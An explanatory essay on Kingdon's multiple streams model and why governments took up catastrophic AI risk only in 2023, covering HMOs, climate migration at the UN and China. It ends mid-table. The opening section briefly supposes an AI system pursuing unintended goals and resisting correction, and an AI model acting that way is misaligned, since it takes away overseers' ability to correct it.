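# Kingdon's Multiple Streams Model and the Timing of Catastrophic AI Risk in Diplomacy

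## What does Kingdon's model say?

The multiple streams model is a theory of how subjects get a government's attention. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set it out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book about the federal government in Washington. Many scholars call it the multiple streams framework, or MSF. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political circumstances each develop at their own pace and for their own reasons, and that policy changes when somebody joins all three during a short period when that is possible. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 English-language journal articles that applied the model between 2014 and 2022. These covered 66 countries, and health was the most common subject. The model needs some adaptation before it can be applied to international bodies.

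Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or comparable harm. The cause could be misuse, as when somebody uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon, or malfunction, as when a system pursues goals its developers never intended and resists correction. The term does not cover harms such as biased hiring software and lost jobs. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the danger, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Yet governments first took up the risk together in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on it at Bletchley Park in England. Most of the arguments were old by then. Kingdon built his model to answer questions like why governments responded to them in 2023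 and not in 2015 or 2019.

### Agendas and alternatives

People often explain a burst of government interest by saying that an idea's time had come. Kingdon asked why an idea's time comes when it does. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, he objected to the phrase because it suggests an irresistible movement sweeping everything aside, and so hides the conditions that have to hold before a government will act. The question arises because, as Signé (2026) observes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, policymakers everywhere face more problems than they have attention or resources for. As a result, only some problems get onto the agenda, and governments never adopt some of the policies that do get there.

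To answer this question, Kingdon interviewed more than 240 participants in federal policymaking, mostly in health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. He conducted the interviews in panels, returning to the same fields over time.

Much of what Kingdon found depends on a distinction between agendas and alternatives. An agenda is the list of subjects to which officials, and the people close to them, are paying serious attention at a given time. Alternatives are the proposals they are considering for dealing with a subject. For example, price controls and national health insurance are alternatives for dealing with the rising cost of hospital care, which is an agenda item. Kingdon found that different people dominate agendas and alternatives. A president, a cabinet secretary or a prominent senator can put a subject on the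 agenda almost by talking about it, but has much less control over which proposals are available. Those come from civil servants, congressional staff, academics and analysts who are rarely known to the public.

It is fair to wonder whether anybody can tell the two apart in practice. There is some recent evidence that they can, at least in what politicians say. Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media*, had two political scientists independently sort about 4,200 tweets by US senators into those about a problem, those about a solution, and the rest. The two agreed on roughly nine tweets in ten. In the part of the sample set aside for training a classifier, a little under 40 per cent of the tweets raised a problem and about 21 per cent offered a solution. (That tells us about public talk, of course. It cannot settle whether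 problems and solutions develop separately inside government.)

Kingdon also distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying serious attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. A subject can stay on the governmental agenda for years, prompting speeches, hearings and commissions, without ever reaching the decision agenda.

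### What Kingdon took from the garbage can

Kingdon adapted the streams from *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), an article about organisations, and universities in particular. It describes "organised anarchies", which have three properties. Their members have inconsistent and ill-defined preferences and often discover what they want by acting. The members do not really understand how their organisation works and get by on trial and error. They also come and go, and the time they give a question varies, so the people who decide it may not be those who started on it.

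Four things circulate in such an organisation: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities, which are occasions when the organisation has to produce something that counts as a decision. Each choice opportunity is a garbage can, as in the article's title, into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have to hand. The outcome depends on the mix in the can at the time. Solutions can come before problems. In one of the article's examples, a firm may buy a computer because someone with computers to sell went looking for problems a computer might solve, rather than because the firm had trouble with its payroll and searched for a solution.

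Cohen and colleagues turned this into a simulation that illustrates how scarce attention can be. Ten decision makers face ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Together they have 5.5 units of energy per period, or 110 in total, and a coefficient of 0.6 reduces that to 66 units of useful work. Resolving all twenty problems takes 22 units under the lightest load (1.1 each) and 66 under the heaviest (3.3 each), so the organisation can deal with everything in the worst case only if it wastes nothing. In practice it wastes a good deal. Each participant works on whichever open choice looks nearest to being finished, problems attach themselves to choices by the same rule, and nobody ranks the problems by importance unless the organisation's structure builds in priorities. A choice that comes up while the problems are attached to other choices can be made quickly without resolving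 any of them.

Kingdon adapted the garbage can model, keeping its idea of separate streams but changing what the streams were. He wrote that each of the four streams in that model has "a life of its own, largely unrelated to the others", in a passage from his book extracted on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page. His own model has three streams: problems, policies and politics. Participants move among all three, and something closer to a window replaces the choice opportunity.

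Kingdon also kept the assumptions about people, which Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) state most clearly among modern writers in *Travelling Far and Wide?*. Most policymakers do not know early on which policy they prefer, though they may know that they want to stay in office. They form their preferences along the way, so others can influence them by how they present a proposal. They have very little time for any single issue. They also work under ambiguity, which means that people can think about the same circumstances in several ways. More information reduces uncertainty, which is a lack of information, but it does not reduce ambiguity. Herweg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which people looking at the same figures could treat as a matter of public health, civil rights or the economy.

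Critics of the model doubt that the streams are independent, and Herweg and colleagues do not insist that they are. They treat independence as a conceptual device. An analyst follows each stream as if it ran alone, to see what happened in it before somebody joined the streams.

### The problem stream

The problem stream consists of the conditions that people try to have recognised as problems needing government action. People put up with many bad conditions without regarding them as problems. A condition becomes a problem when people come to believe that they should do something about it, and a public problem when they believe that government should.

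Officials learn about conditions in three main ways. The first is through indicators, which are routinely tracked figures such as unemployment, emissions or crime. A marked change in an indicator attracts attention. The second is through focusing events, such as accidents, crises and other visible events that draw attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland's standard definition covers sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm later, so a near miss can qualify. The third is through feedback on existing programmes, including complaints, evaluations and budget overruns.

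None of these is enough on its own. Kingdon thought that even a major event rarely holds attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds", as Cairney and Zahariadis quote him. Somebody also has to interpret what has happened. People judge a condition against their values or against how other countries are doing, or they put it in a category, which can strongly affect which policy seems right. Kingdon's example was public transport for disabled people. Seen as a transport question, it could be addressed fairly cheaply with subsidised taxis and dial-a-ride vans, but seen as a civil rights question, it called for lifts on buses and in underground stations, because anything less meant separate treatment.

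Kingdon said less about who does this interpreting. *The Multiple Streams Framework and the Problem Broker* (Knaggård, 2015) added the problem broker, someone who works to have a condition accepted as a public problem, with or without proposing a solution. The idea came from Knaggård's research on climate policy, where scientists argued publicly that climate change demanded political action but deliberately did not say which action. Earlier versions of the model had no term for this role. The scientists were not promoting a policy, but by establishing how politicians understood the problem, they made some policies easier to promote and others harder.

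According to Knaggård, brokers frame a problem successfully by combining knowledge about the condition with values, which explain why anybody should care, and emotion, which sets the tone. Brokers also need persistence, credibility and access to policymakers, and must know whom to approach and when.

### The policy stream

The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists develop, criticise and combine, whether or not a problem is pressing. Kingdon described a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. He compared this process to biology's primeval soup, with ideas floating about, colliding and combining. Wholly new ideas appear occasionally, but most change comes from recombining existing ones.

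Much of this activity is what Kingdon called softening up. Advocates propose an idea, listen to the objections, amend it and propose it again, until people who once found it outlandish have grown used to it. This often takes years. Attention shifts much faster, and Cairney and Zahariadis stress that an official who starts designing a solution only once a problem has become urgent will probably find that attention has moved elsewhere before the design is finished. The solution therefore has to be designed before the problem becomes urgent. Very often it is, though foresight has little to do with it. People devise solutions for some other problem, to justify their organisation's existence, or to help somebody win an election.

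Most ideas in the soup come to nothing. The survivors tend to meet five criteria:

- Technical feasibility: would it work if somebody tried to carry it out? When Britain privatised its state industries this was less of a difficulty for telecoms than for the railways.
- Fit with the values of the specialists themselves.
- Tolerable cost, which is why advocates so often end up promoting a slimmed-down version of what they first had in mind.
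- Acceptability to the public, or to the part of the public that matters for the subject.
- A reasonable chance that elected decision makers will be receptive.

The last two are guesses about politics that specialists make well before any politician has looked at the proposal. Influence also runs the other way. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. Officials do not much like dwelling on a problem they can do nothing about.

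### The politics stream

The politics stream consists of public mood, changes of leadership and organised interests. In diplomacy, it also includes relations between states. Kingdon uses "mood" to mean what officials believe public opinion to be, which they judge from their mail, their constituents and the press as much as from polls. They can be wrong about it and still act on it. Turnover matters because sitting officials have usually made up their minds about a subject, so replacing them is often the quickest way to get a different answer. Politicians also consider the balance between organised interests. The choice is easy when these groups agree, but when they conflict, politicians have to estimate how much offending the losing side will hurt them.

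Specialists in the policy stream reach agreement by persuading one another with evidence and argument, while people in the politics stream reach it by bargaining. A senator may support a bill because it contains something for the senator's state, even without believing the case for it.

Herweg and colleagues argue that, as well as a favourable climate, an idea also needs at least one person in an elected leadership position, such as the responsible minister, who actively backs it and is willing to assemble a majority for it.

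### Windows, coupling and the people who do it

A policy window is a short period in which somebody can join the three streams. Only events in the problem stream or the politics stream open one, so a new policy proposal doesn't open a window, however good it is. A problem window opens when an indicator worsens sharply, or when a crisis or bad feedback concentrates attention. Herweg and colleagues think a government is especially likely to act if it fears that the problem will cost it the next election. A political window opens when the government changes or the national mood swings.

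The kind of window affects how people argue for a proposal. After a disaster, advocates have to show that it would deal with the problem that has drawn attention. After an election, they show the new leaders that it fits their programme, and may then have to find a problem for it to solve.

Windows also differ in how predictable they are. Some open on a schedule, set by annual budgets, expiring laws and elections. Others open without notice, as when a bridge collapses or a leader dies. Predictability does not depend on whether a window opens in the problem stream or the politics stream. The scheduled review of a troubled programme can open a problem window on a known date, while a sudden resignation opens a political window that nobody had planned for. Predictable or not, windows stay open only briefly, and most close before anyone uses them.

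Coupling means joining a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity. Partial coupling joins only two of the three. Ministers may agree that a problem is serious and be keen to be seen acting, but find that nobody has a workable proposal. Or a good proposal may match a recognised problem, but the people in power are unwilling to take it up. Kingdon thought that partial coupling could put a subject on the governmental agenda, but that the subject would seldom reach the decision agenda until somebody supplied the missing element.

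Governments do sometimes act without a worked-out proposal. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argue that the standard model overlooks such cases. They propose that when a focusing event opens a policy window and nobody knows enough to have prepared a solution, policymakers adopt an ad hoc one that looks good enough for the moment. If they are right, an empty policy stream does not always prevent action, though it probably affects the quality of what governments do.

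Policy entrepreneurs usually couple the streams. They are people or bodies that invest time, reputation or money in promoting a proposal, and can be politicians, officials, lobbyists or academics. Kingdon described them as waiting around government with their solutions ready, looking for a problem to attach them to. If officials reject a proposal, the entrepreneur may bring it back later, take it to a different institution or attach it to a different problem. Herweg and colleagues warn against assuming that entrepreneurs are master strategists. An entrepreneur may have found the proposal by accident and be promoting it to advance a career.

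Knaggård admits that the difference between an entrepreneur and a problem broker is small, and one person can be both. They differ in what they ask for. A broker calls for somebody to do something about a problem, while an entrepreneur calls for the government to take a particular action.

### Health maintenance organisations, 1970 to 1973

The first of several cases that open Kingdon's book concerns health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide members with medical care for a fixed payment in advance. American doctors and hospitals at the time usually charged for each service, so they earned more when patients needed more treatment. Because an HMO's payment is fixed, it does better financially if its members stay well.

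In this case, the problem stream included an indicator and feedback, and both pointed to medical costs. Congress had created Medicare, the federal insurance programme for the elderly, and Medicaid, the programme for the poor, in 1965. The cost of both rose much faster than their designers had expected. By the time Richard Nixon became president in 1969, officials in the responsible department already knew from their own budget that medical costs were a problem.

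In the policy stream, the basic idea was decades old. Prepaid group practice, in which a team of doctors looks after enrolled members for a set fee, had developed partly to get medical care to workers on remote construction sites, and Kaiser Permanente had been running it on a large scale in California since the 1940s. Its origins had nothing to do with federal budgets. Paul Ellwood, a physician who headed a health policy group in Minneapolis, built an argument about financial incentives around the practice and named it the "health maintenance organisation". This is the kind of recombination Kingdon described. The new name also helped with softening up, because "prepaid group practice" had enemies among doctors, some of whom thought it sounded like socialised medicine.

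The proposal did well on the criteria for survival. Kaiser's experience showed it was feasible. It would cost the Treasury little compared with national health insurance. It also relied on competition among private plans, which suited a Republican administration.

In the politics stream, turnover had brought in new people who wanted their own health policy, all the more because Senator Edward Kennedy and other Democrats were campaigning for national health insurance. Kennedy's plan addressed the same rising costs and had the support of serious specialists, but the White House opposed it. In the model's terms, it was a partial coupling, because it joined a problem and a proposal but lacked support in the politics stream.

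The three streams joined partly by luck. According to Melnyk and colleagues, the head of a policy group happened to sit beside one of Nixon's top officials on a flight. The official described the trouble with Medicare, his neighbour suggested HMOs, and the idea was moving towards policy within weeks. (Their description of HMOs as private, competitive health insurance is too loose, because the proposal centred on a fixed payment and its effect on care providers' incentives.) Ellwood, the head of the policy group, is the policy entrepreneur here. He hardly had to act as a problem broker, because the officials he was talking to had already accepted that they had a problem.

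This window is harder to classify. It was probably partly a problem window, because costs were rising, and partly a political one, because a new administration was looking for an initiative. Real cases often mix the two.

HMOs reached the decision agenda quickly, but passing a law took much longer. Nixon recommended HMOs to Congress in February 1971. The American Medical Association, which represented doctors, lobbied against them, the administration became less enthusiastic, and members of Congress bargained over what an HMO would have to offer its members. Nixon signed the Health Maintenance Organization Act in December 1973, nearly four years after officials first took to the idea.

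The conversation on the plane mattered because Ellwood had a proposal that had been working in California for a generation, and the official's administration was looking for one. If the official had complained about Medicare to some other passenger in 1970, he would have come away without a proposal. Ten years earlier, there were no Medicare bills to worry about, and the White House would have had no use for Ellwood's idea. People tend to repeat the part about the plane, which can make the whole episode look like an accident.

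## Can a model of Washington politics explain diplomacy?

Nearly everything in the history of HMOs happened inside one government, which could pass a law for the whole country. Diplomacy has no real equivalent to such a government. The leaders of the United Nations are not chosen in a general election, and most of what its members agree on is not binding.

Cairney and Zahariadis think some of the model would hold in any political system. Ambiguity and lack of time affect a foreign minister preparing for a summit as much as a senator. The separation of the streams comes more from American institutions, because in Kingdon's Washington the people who raised subjects were mostly different people from those who wrote proposals.

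Kingdon's model is popular, but *How Climate‐Induced Migration Entered the UN Policy Agenda in 2007–2010* (Jakobsson, 2021) describes applications at the global level as rare.

### American foreign policy and the European Union

Durant and Diehl (1989), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*, first extended the model, taking it from American domestic policy to American foreign policy. In Cairney's summary of their argument, in *What is Evolutionary Theory and How Does it Inform Policy Studies?*, a president dealing with foreign affairs both raises issues and directly influences which solutions officials produce and adopt. The gap between attention to an issue and proposals for addressing it can therefore disappear, and policy can change faster than Kingdon expected.

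Durant and Diehl also thought that Kingdon's picture of proposals evolving gradually was too narrow. They wanted the model to allow for sudden, large departures as well, and borrowed the idea of mutation from evolutionary biology. Cairney's illustration is the New Deal, which he likens to a new species, whereas the usual small adjustment is more like humans with shorter fingernails. (He adds that the line between the two is less clear than Durant and Diehl's scheme suggests.)

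If they are right, a head of government who becomes interested in AI risk could put it on the agenda and commission a proposal almost at once, with little of the softening up that domestic policy requires. But other governments must also sign a declaration, and a president cannot order them to.

The European Union is a closer parallel to diplomacy because it divides power among several institutions and the member states, and it is often unclear which of them is responsible for a subject. Cairney and Zahariadis describe studies in which people compete to define a problem because the definition can determine which institution takes the lead. Advocates also go from one institution to another looking for a sympathetic one, which political scientists call venue shopping. Diplomacy offers even more venues. Someone who wants governments to discuss AI can approach the G7, the OECD or the UN, or persuade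 a government to hold a new meeting.

*Ambiguity and Choice in European Public Policy* (Zahariadis, 2007) used the model to examine two oddities of the EU: political power matters a great deal there even though no institution clearly outranks the others, and expert communities have limited influence. Both seem at least as true of the UN.

Ten years later, Herweg looked for functional equivalents of Kingdon's concepts, meaning things that do the same job in the EU as an election or a congressional committee does in Washington. Herweg also split coupling into agenda coupling, which gets a proposal onto the decision agenda, and decision coupling, which gets it adopted. In a parliament, decision coupling means building a majority through package deals and concessions. The equivalent in diplomacy is agreeing a text that every delegation can accept, which is a different job from getting the subject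 onto the agenda and may need different people.

The domestic and international levels also affect each other. In *Multilevel reinforcing dynamics*, Rietig traced how European energy policies, adopted partly for energy security and partly to lead on climate, influenced the international agenda. The resulting global commitments then influenced European policy on renewable energy.

Such changes can happen without a worsening problem. *The Power of Framing* (Ballereau and Saurugger, 2026) sets out to explain why the EU's instruments for managing wildfire risk have changed since the 1980s while the pattern of fires has stayed largely the same.

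### What has to change for intergovernmental bodies

The largest change concerns what counts as a result. International bodies can rarely legislate, so they rely on declarations, non-binding agreements, new institutions and persuasion. Jakobsson argues that a declaration of intent can therefore count as the outcome of a policy window, especially if later work builds on it. She considers the governmental agenda more useful here than the decision agenda, because binding decisions are much less common. This is reasonable and fits Kingdon's interest in how subjects become issues, but it is a much weaker standard, because governments can agree to a sentence in a communiqué while giving up almost nothing.

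The problem stream needs less adjustment. Indicators and focusing events work much as before, but governments are more likely to see something as an international problem if it crosses borders, like trade or a pandemic, than if it is local, like bad roads. The venue also affects how a problem is framed. In Jakobsson's example, education might be a question of teachers' qualifications or taxes in national politics and one of equality and human rights at the UN.

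In the politics stream, the heads of international organisations take over part of an administration's role. They cannot compel states to act, but they can set priorities for their staff and use their position to draw attention to a subject. Elections in member states also matter, because a new government may want different things from the same negotiation. Host governments have influence too. The G7 presidency rotates each year, and the government that holds it has a large say in what the leaders discuss. During that year it can raise a subject much as a US president can, though it has much less power to decide the outcome.

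Summits and conferences also make many diplomatic windows predictable. Cairney and Zahariadis note that when an opportunity recurs, people know roughly how long it will last and the process is more orderly. When a crisis opens a window without notice, many issues compete to get through before it closes. An advocate who knows a negotiation will open in 18 months can prepare a text and find a friendly delegation. But if something happens a week after a summit, diplomats may have to wait a year to address it at the next one.

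National mood is the hardest part of Kingdon's model to adapt to diplomacy. Jakobsson replaces it with "public mood", the values and concerns against which the public, policymakers and organisations judge new problems and proposals at a given time. But the world has no single electorate. A problem that threatens a government's re-election may force it to act, but the UN cannot lose an election. The pressure has to reach each government separately, and enough of them at about the same time. Analysts also risk inferring a favourable public mood from the fact that a proposal succeeded.

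### Climate migration at the UN

The best available precedent for AI risk is Jakobsson's own case, climate-induced migration, which is migration that climate change has helped to cause. A report for the UN Environment Programme introduced the phrase "environmental refugees" in 1985, and for two decades mostly academics discussed the subject. Alarmists predicted huge movements of people, and sceptics replied that the idea was close to a myth. In 2007, politicians, charities and newspapers took up the issue.

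At a climate conference in Cancún in late 2010, governments included displacement, migration and planned relocation in a framework on adapting to climate change. Paragraph 14(f) invites them to "enhance understanding, coordination and cooperation" on these issues but doesn't commit them to anything substantial.

To find out why this happened when it did, Jakobsson interviewed 23 practitioners and five academics between 2016 and 2021, for about an hour each. Sixteen of the 28 had been centrally involved, at bodies such as the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the International Organization for Migration, the Red Cross federation and the Norwegian Refugee Council. She asked whether they thought the period had been pivotal, what had caused the change and what they had been trying to achieve. She then sorted the transcripts by the categories of Kingdon's model.

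In the problem stream, two hurricanes failed to push climate migration onto the agenda, although Mitch displaced thousands of people in Central America in 1998 and Katrina did the same in the United States in 2005. Interviewees pointed to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which led aid organisations to think harder about displacement. The tsunami was caused by an earthquake, not climate change, so a focusing event apparently doesn't have to be an example of the problem it draws attention to. Interviewees also frequently mentioned the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, which named migration among the most important consequences of warming. In the same year, several reports described climate migrants as a threat to international stability, and the UN Security Council held its first proper debate on climate and security.

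The main development in the policy stream was that specialists organised. Humanitarian agencies had worked with displaced people for decades, but from 2008 several met in a joint sub-group on climate change, migration and displacement. They lobbied delegations, wrote submissions, held side events and supplied evidence. They wanted the climate debate to be about human beings. One founder of the sub-group told Jakobsson, "I mean, polar bears were the face of climate change, not people." They soon decided to present migration as a question of adaptation, meaning how societies adjust to a changing climate.

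The politics stream had become more favourable to anything connected with climate. UN climate conferences had grown, and delegations had become more professional. Interviewees mentioned Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* and Barack Obama taking office in 2009. The Bali Action Plan of 2007 gave adaptation equal standing with cutting emissions for the first time. UNHCR also had a new head, António Guterres, later the UN's Secretary-General, who made climate displacement one of his themes. He did so partly because Gore's film had impressed him and partly because he wanted UNHCR to remain the leading agency on displacement, ahead of the International Organization for Migration.

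The security framing of the problem, with its waves of migrants arriving in rich countries, opened the policy window by getting the attention of politicians and the public. Many of the humanitarian specialists disliked it. One interviewee said that the "horror stories" had done no good but were at least alarming enough to make people think. The security framing lacked a proposal that these specialists were willing to promote. The humanitarian framing had one, and it suited a negotiation already under way. The advocates knew that an adaptation framework was coming up, saw it as their way in, and got their paragraph into it.

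Jakobsson also asks why none of this happened earlier. The security argument was available by 1997, when the environmentalist Norman Myers warned that environmental refugees could become one of the great crises of the age, and Hurricane Mitch struck a year later. But according to Jakobsson, there was not yet enough political interest in climate change, and too few advocates were working together. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it compares the same issue at two different times, which counts against the idea that the UN acted simply because someone had finally pointed out the danger.

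Interviews are also good for learning about informal conversations and motives that official documents leave out, such as Guterres's rivalry with another agency, but they are weaker evidence of cause. Jakobsson's interviewees were looking back six years or more, and people who have campaigned for something have reason to believe the campaign mattered. Because she sorted their answers into three streams, her results were bound to contain three streams. She also defines a window as a short period when conditions in all three streams are favourable, which makes it hard to imagine a success without one, and this window was not especially short, at about three years. Cairney and Zahariadis report a similar complaint about the model in general, that researchers tend to identify windows only after the event.

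Jakobsson concludes that the rise would have been much less likely without all of these factors together. One successful case can't show which of them were necessary. Finding that out would require studying similar issues that failed, or many organisations at once, as some statistical work does.

### Does the model apply to China?

An agreement on catastrophic AI risk that excluded China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. The Chinese government faces no contested elections and censors the press, so several of Kingdon's mechanisms look doubtful there. Herweg and colleagues still argue that the model can work in autocracies, and offer 16 hypotheses about how. None of their examples concerns AI, but several of the hypotheses can be applied to it fairly easily.

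They expect problem brokers in an autocracy to be officials or people close to the leadership, particularly where the media are tightly controlled. An open letter from scientists would then matter less in Beijing than a briefing by an adviser the leaders already trust. They also expect officials to be more willing to report a problem that the government's own policy did not cause. A Chinese official could then safely describe AI risk as a danger that American companies were creating, but would find it harder to say the same about China's own AI programme.

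Autocrats pay most attention to conditions that threaten their hold on power. An AI system that nobody can control should therefore worry a ruling party whose authority depends on control. But Herweg and colleagues point out that governments often treat falling behind their competitors as a problem. If China's leaders think the main problem with AI is that the United States is ahead, they have a reason to speed up AI development.

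In the policy stream, the leader's likely approval matters most, and a favoured project may go ahead even if it is expensive or technically doubtful. One study of China found that technically infeasible proposals could even do better than feasible ones, because they needed attention from top leaders. Herweg and colleagues doubt that this holds generally.

Political windows open when a leader or another senior figure is replaced, as when Deng Xiaoping's rise in the late 1970s led to economic reform. By 2023 Xi Jinping had led the Communist Party for more than a decade, so a window of this kind would have had to come from changes lower down. Where the leader has delegated a subject, the support of the official responsible can be enough to put it on the agenda. Organised interests can still block a change, as the property industry and local governments twice did with a reform of the rules on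 urban demolition. AI companies could presumably try something similar.

The greater difficulty is finding evidence. Herweg and colleagues worry less about whether the model suits autocracies than about whether outsiders can find out what is happening in them. China signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Its leaders may have accepted the risk as a problem, or its diplomats may simply have wanted a say in the talks, and the signature fits both explanations equally well. Because what happened in the streams before China signed is mostly not public, claims about its reasons deserve less confidence than claims about what it agreed to.

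### When is a subject on the diplomatic agenda?

If any declaration counts as success, the model becomes too easy to confirm. It helps to separate three steps, each of which costs governments more than the one before:

1. A mention. Governments refer to catastrophic AI risk in a document that they have agreed together. General language about ethical or trustworthy AI does not count, and neither does a report by an agency's staff or outside experts.
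2. A dedicated meeting or a standing item. Governments meet specifically about the risk, or give it a regular place on the programme of an existing body. A standing item is stronger evidence than a single meeting, because it can outlast the host's enthusiasm.
3. A decision with money or duties attached. Governments jointly commit funds or staff, or accept obligations that they could be caught breaking.

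A mention or a meeting is a sign that a subject is on Kingdon's governmental agenda. Only the third step shows that it has got through the decision agenda. The steps need not come in order. A single summit can produce both a meeting and a mention, and a subject can slip back if nobody calls the next meeting.

Climate migration gives some idea of how slow this can be. The first step, the Cancún paragraph, came 25 years after the 1985 report. The second, the Nansen Initiative, started in 2011 as a consultative platform on the subject for states and organisations. The 2015 Paris climate conference then called for a Task Force on Displacement to draw up recommendations. Some of the language from both went into the UN's 2018 compact on migration, which is not legally binding. In 2021 Jakobsson still found no comprehensive international plan for the problem.

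When a government funds an AI safety institute at home, it spends real money, and it may well do so because of diplomacy. But this domestic decision reaches the third step only if governments have promised one another to make it.

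## Why did governments not treat catastrophic AI risk as a problem before 2023?

Public warnings about catastrophic AI risk became common in 2014. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking said that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a book-length case for concern. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, also mentions Bill Gates, who publicly asked in 2015 why more people were not afraid. The same year, Elon Musk, who had also warned of the risk, founded OpenAI with Sam Altman as a non-profit that would build powerful AI for everyone's benefit.

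Later warnings included probability estimates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, and the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten.

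These people had much of what Knaggård says problem brokers need. Hawking and Gates had credibility, and the prospect of extinction has emotional force. They were weaker on knowledge of the condition itself, because they were describing machines that nobody had built, and listeners could easily treat the subject as science fiction. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, came close to doing so at the UN General Assembly in 2019, when he asked whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the old or "pink-eyed terminators" sent back from the future. Ritchie and colleagues think the speech brought the focus back to the most extreme risks, though they add that it did not immediately lead to any policy. Their reading seems generous, because the line sounds like a joke.

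### Indicators, events and feedback

Before 2023, none of Kingdon's three sources (indicators, focusing events and feedback) told officials much about catastrophic AI risk.

No government seems to have published an indicator of catastrophic AI risk before 2023. Schiff (2023) points out in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* that the international AI indices mostly measured data infrastructure, research output and skilled workers. On these measures, a country whose AI systems were becoming more powerful appeared to be doing well. Surveys of researchers were a poor substitute because they recorded opinions about a future event and did not track anything that was already getting worse. The British government promised in 2021 to monitor AI progress more precisely, but according to *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), the order for a central function to identify and monitor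 AI risks across the economy came in a white paper of March 2023.

Harmful events did occur, and Schiff lists wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes. Because a near miss can count as a focusing event, a small accident could in principle have drawn attention to a much larger danger. But these events showed discrimination and faulty products, and people who wanted governments to address those problems cited them as evidence.

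AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, probably gave the most striking demonstration of AI's growing power when it beat a world champion at the board game Go. Ritchie and colleagues credit the victory with encouraging Chinese investment in advanced AI and adding momentum to China's national AI plan. It therefore helped establish falling behind in AI as a problem.

Governments had no public programme for reducing catastrophic AI risk, so there was none to get feedback on. They did get feedback on the rules they already had. *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), by the UK Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, reported complaints that the law on AI was unclear, that regulators' responsibilities overlapped and that small firms without lawyers found it hard to navigate. Such complaints give a government reasons to simplify regulation, but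 no information about whether a future system might escape control.

### Why preparing is harder than responding

Other hazards that have not yet happened face similar difficulties. The political scientist Rob DeLeo studied several in a book on what he calls anticipatory policymaking, or acting to prevent a problem before it occurs. He told Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, that governments spend far more on relief than on preparation in almost every field, from public health to emerging technologies. They are reluctant to spend scarce money on something that may never happen, and people generally find it hard to think about the future when the present is demanding enough.

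DeLeo has more hope for indicators than for the other two ways to get policymakers' attention, focusing events and feedback. A focusing event comes too late for prevention, and feedback arises only when somebody evaluates an existing policy, but indicators can give a warning. His main example is bird flu, where officials can count cases and deaths, look for patterns and forecast how the disease might develop. Somebody still has to persuade policymakers that the figures are signs of an emerging crisis, while others offer competing interpretations.

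Bird flu infects and kills some people without causing a pandemic, so there are cases and deaths to count. The equivalent for AI is much less clear. Researchers could measure how well systems performed and how much computing power went into training them, but they had no agreed way to estimate danger from those measurements. Advocates for the issue of climate migration, the precedent from the UN, could cite a report by a scientific panel that governments had set up. AI had no such panel before 2023.

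DeLeo identifies another difficulty, which arises after a government agrees to prepare. Politicians like to see results from their spending, but nobody could test the plans for a bird flu pandemic because the pandemic didn't come. A minister who spent money on preventing an AI catastrophe would have the same trouble showing that the spending had achieved anything.

In *Shocks and Politics*, Bussell (2025) argues that governments prepare for disasters when a capable state has motivated leaders, contrary to the view that they respond to disasters but rarely have reason to prepare for them. In her account, past exposure to a hazard can provide the motivation, so a government that has lived through floods may prepare for the next one. No government had lived through an AI catastrophe before 2023, so that source of motivation was missing.

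### What governments thought the problem was

Legislators and officials did take an interest in AI during these years. In 2016 a House of Commons committee worried about biased systems and recommended further study before regulation. Two years later a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane", though still pressing. It concentrated on bias, privacy and the market power of large technology companies. In the United States, a commission created by Congress warned in 2021 that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

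Schiff's study uses the multiple streams model to give a more systematic picture of the American government. The government had collected 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 on AI.gov as its key strategic papers on AI. Schiff left out a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. The remaining 63 ran to about 2,300 pages and included strategies, budget papers, technical reports and some international agreements. Most came from the executive branch.

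Schiff coded the documents paragraph by paragraph, recording every focusing event, indicator, problem and solution, and how each document framed AI and whether it referred to experts or the public. This produced more than 4,100 coded paragraphs. Schiff also calculated what share of each document's problems belonged to each type, so that the longest documents would not dominate the results.

The types fall into three groups. "Traditional" problems concern economic growth, security and competition with other countries. "Transformative" ones concern social and ethical aims. "Hybrid" ones sound ethical, but agencies often discussed them as a means to something else. The Department of Commerce, for example, noted that suspicions of bias might slow the adoption of AI. The final list had sixteen problems:

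| Group | Problems in Schiff's list |
|---|---|
| Traditional | Data quality and access; misuse and hostile actors; performance and reliability; realising benefits; security and military; workforce and education |
| Hybrid | Accountability and responsibility; privacy; safety; transparency; trust |
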